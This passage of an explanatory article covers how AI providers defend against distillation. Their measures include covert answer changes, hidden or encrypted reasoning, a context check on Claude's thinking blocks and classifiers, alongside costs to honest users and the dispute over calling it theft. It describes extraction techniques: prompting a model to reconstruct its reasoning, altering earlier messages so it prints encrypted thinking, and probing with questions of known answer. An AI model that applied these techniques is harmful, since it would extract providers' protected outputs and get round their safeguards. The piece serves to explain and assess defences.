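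The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, different but still correct ways of reaching an answer, and an inconsistent style. Providers could also switch these customers to a weaker model without telling them. Correct answers in varied forms would harm a wrongly suspected customer less than the deliberate errors of adaptive misinformation, but they might also do less damage to the surrogate.

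The secrecy is meant to stop distillers from noticing the change and working around it. It may not work for long, since the agencies also report that the companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller could, for instance, send problems whose answers it already knows, as the learner does in Canetti and Karchmer's extended method.

### Limiting what an answer reveals

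Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a customer asks how many of 400 delivery routes a company can drop without missing a deadline. The answer may be "37", but the model may first write two thousand words, trying a method, finding a mistake and correcting it. A surrogate trained on this reasoning can learn how to approach similar problems, rather than only the result of this one.

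Providers can thus return or withhold reasoning transcripts, just as they can with an image classifier's full probabilities. Google usually gives users a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic encrypts Claude's. A provider can withhold the full reasoning from every customer without identifying attackers, so the protection works even when an attacker's queries look normal.

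Distillers have tried to get the reasoning anyway, as in the Google campaign. In another attempt, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a reconstruction rather than the original transcript, but it can still serve as training data. Providers can't refuse all such requests, because a student may reasonably ask to see the working of a maths problem. They need a detector to tell distillers from ordinary users, which again risks false alarms.

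Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company closed another route with a technical check. Its API returns each piece of Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Some distillers altered the earlier conversation to make Claude print the reasoning inside. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ.

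The check can refuse a query, but the query's subject doesn't affect the result. It can also reject honest requests, because some developers shorten old messages or change the available tools during a conversation. These developers can avoid the rejection by having the affected blocks removed, but Claude then has to work without its earlier reasoning and may produce significantly more tokens, which customers normally pay for.

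Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It applies the check to all API accounts on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported the results of its countermeasures. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, used a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and penalised persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Without these charges, an attacker could keep rewording blocked queries for free.

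The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a fall of 90 to 99%.

The figure therefore does not measure attempted attacks, accounts or finished answers. A distiller who collected a million answers that included no reasoning would not affect it. The figure would also omit any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

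The figure also does not measure how much worse the distillers' models became, since a 90% fall in data does not necessarily make a copy 90% worse. Krishna and colleagues' sentiment surrogate lost little accuracy with 90% fewer Wikipedia queries. The loss may be larger here because reasoning is much harder to learn than telling positive sentences from negative ones.

Anthropic says its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1% and compares their robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. If the rate refers to individual requests, it is less than a tenth of the best image filter's rate. If it refers to accounts, a single mistake might cut off a company that sends thousands of requests.

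### Conversations that someone else has already had

A developer can also train on logs of other people's conversations. Suppose a company runs a homework helper on top of a commercial chatbot and stores every question and answer. If it sells a million of these conversations, the buyer gets a transfer set without sending any queries. The questions came from real pupils, so no test of inputs could have recognised them as part of an attack. The sale might break the provider's terms or privacy law, but the provider would have to discover it some other way.

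Buying logs is less convenient than running a campaign, because the buyer can't choose the questions. Someone who wanted maths questions, for example, would find few in chat logs like those Khilar used. Logs also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued up-to-date answers.

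Neither Anthropic's February statement nor Google's account of extraction mentions purchased logs, and there is little public evidence of how common they are. The closest reported case involves live queries. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had been routed to Claude, including a request, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. It is unclear whether Moonshot trained on the answers. If it did, the training questions came from Kimi's real users, which is the case where Khilar's theoretical limit on query monitoring applies best.

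Hidden reasoning offers some protection here too, because logs of ordinary chats contain the final answers but not the full reasoning behind them. On several of its latest models, Anthropic also lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, reuse it, so someone who buys a conversation with its encrypted thinking blocks could not have Claude read them from an unrelated account. The final answers are still just as useful to a copier.

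### The cost to honest users and researchers

Stricter account checks also affect legitimate users. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these routes most often. Students, independent researchers and small firms are the customers least likely to have a company's paperwork ready. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to access.

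Secret changes to answers are harder to justify than visible refusals. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. The agencies want providers to tell legitimate researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a provider can do so only if it knows who they are. An unknown researcher who runs thousands of test questions may look much like a distiller, and a secretly weakened model would spoil that researcher's results.

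Anthropic has used both approaches. In a June statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company contrasted its visible interventions against distillation with new, invisible ones against the use of Claude to develop competing models. It estimated that the invisible ones would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed the company had never before announced invisible interventions of this kind.

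Hiding the reasoning affects everyone, including people who study how models reason. According to the newsletter Interconnects, some prominent early research relied on Gemini's visible reasoning before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

### Is it theft?

After the September advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Anthropic's February statement contains totals and an approximate prompt, but no records that an outsider could check. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

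Distillation is common among the companies that accuse others of it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The boundary is contested, however, and Fortune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's accusations, asked where standard industry practice begins.

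Critics also accuse US developers of a double standard, because the developers trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the owners. Authors and publishers have sued several of them, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This weakens the claim that training on someone else's work without permission is theft in itself, though it does not excuse using fraudulent accounts.

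Some of the disagreement is about what governments should do. An industry open letter defending open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also supported distillation, which surprised Willison. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates warn that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open-weight models, even those developed independently.

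Sokhansanj urges policymakers in Lawfare to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. Anthropic argues that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models, and uses this to defend export controls on advanced chips. Its exchange counts alone can't establish that, because they measure only how much the developers asked Claude. To find out how much Claude's answers helped, someone would have to compare the resulting models with similar ones trained without them.
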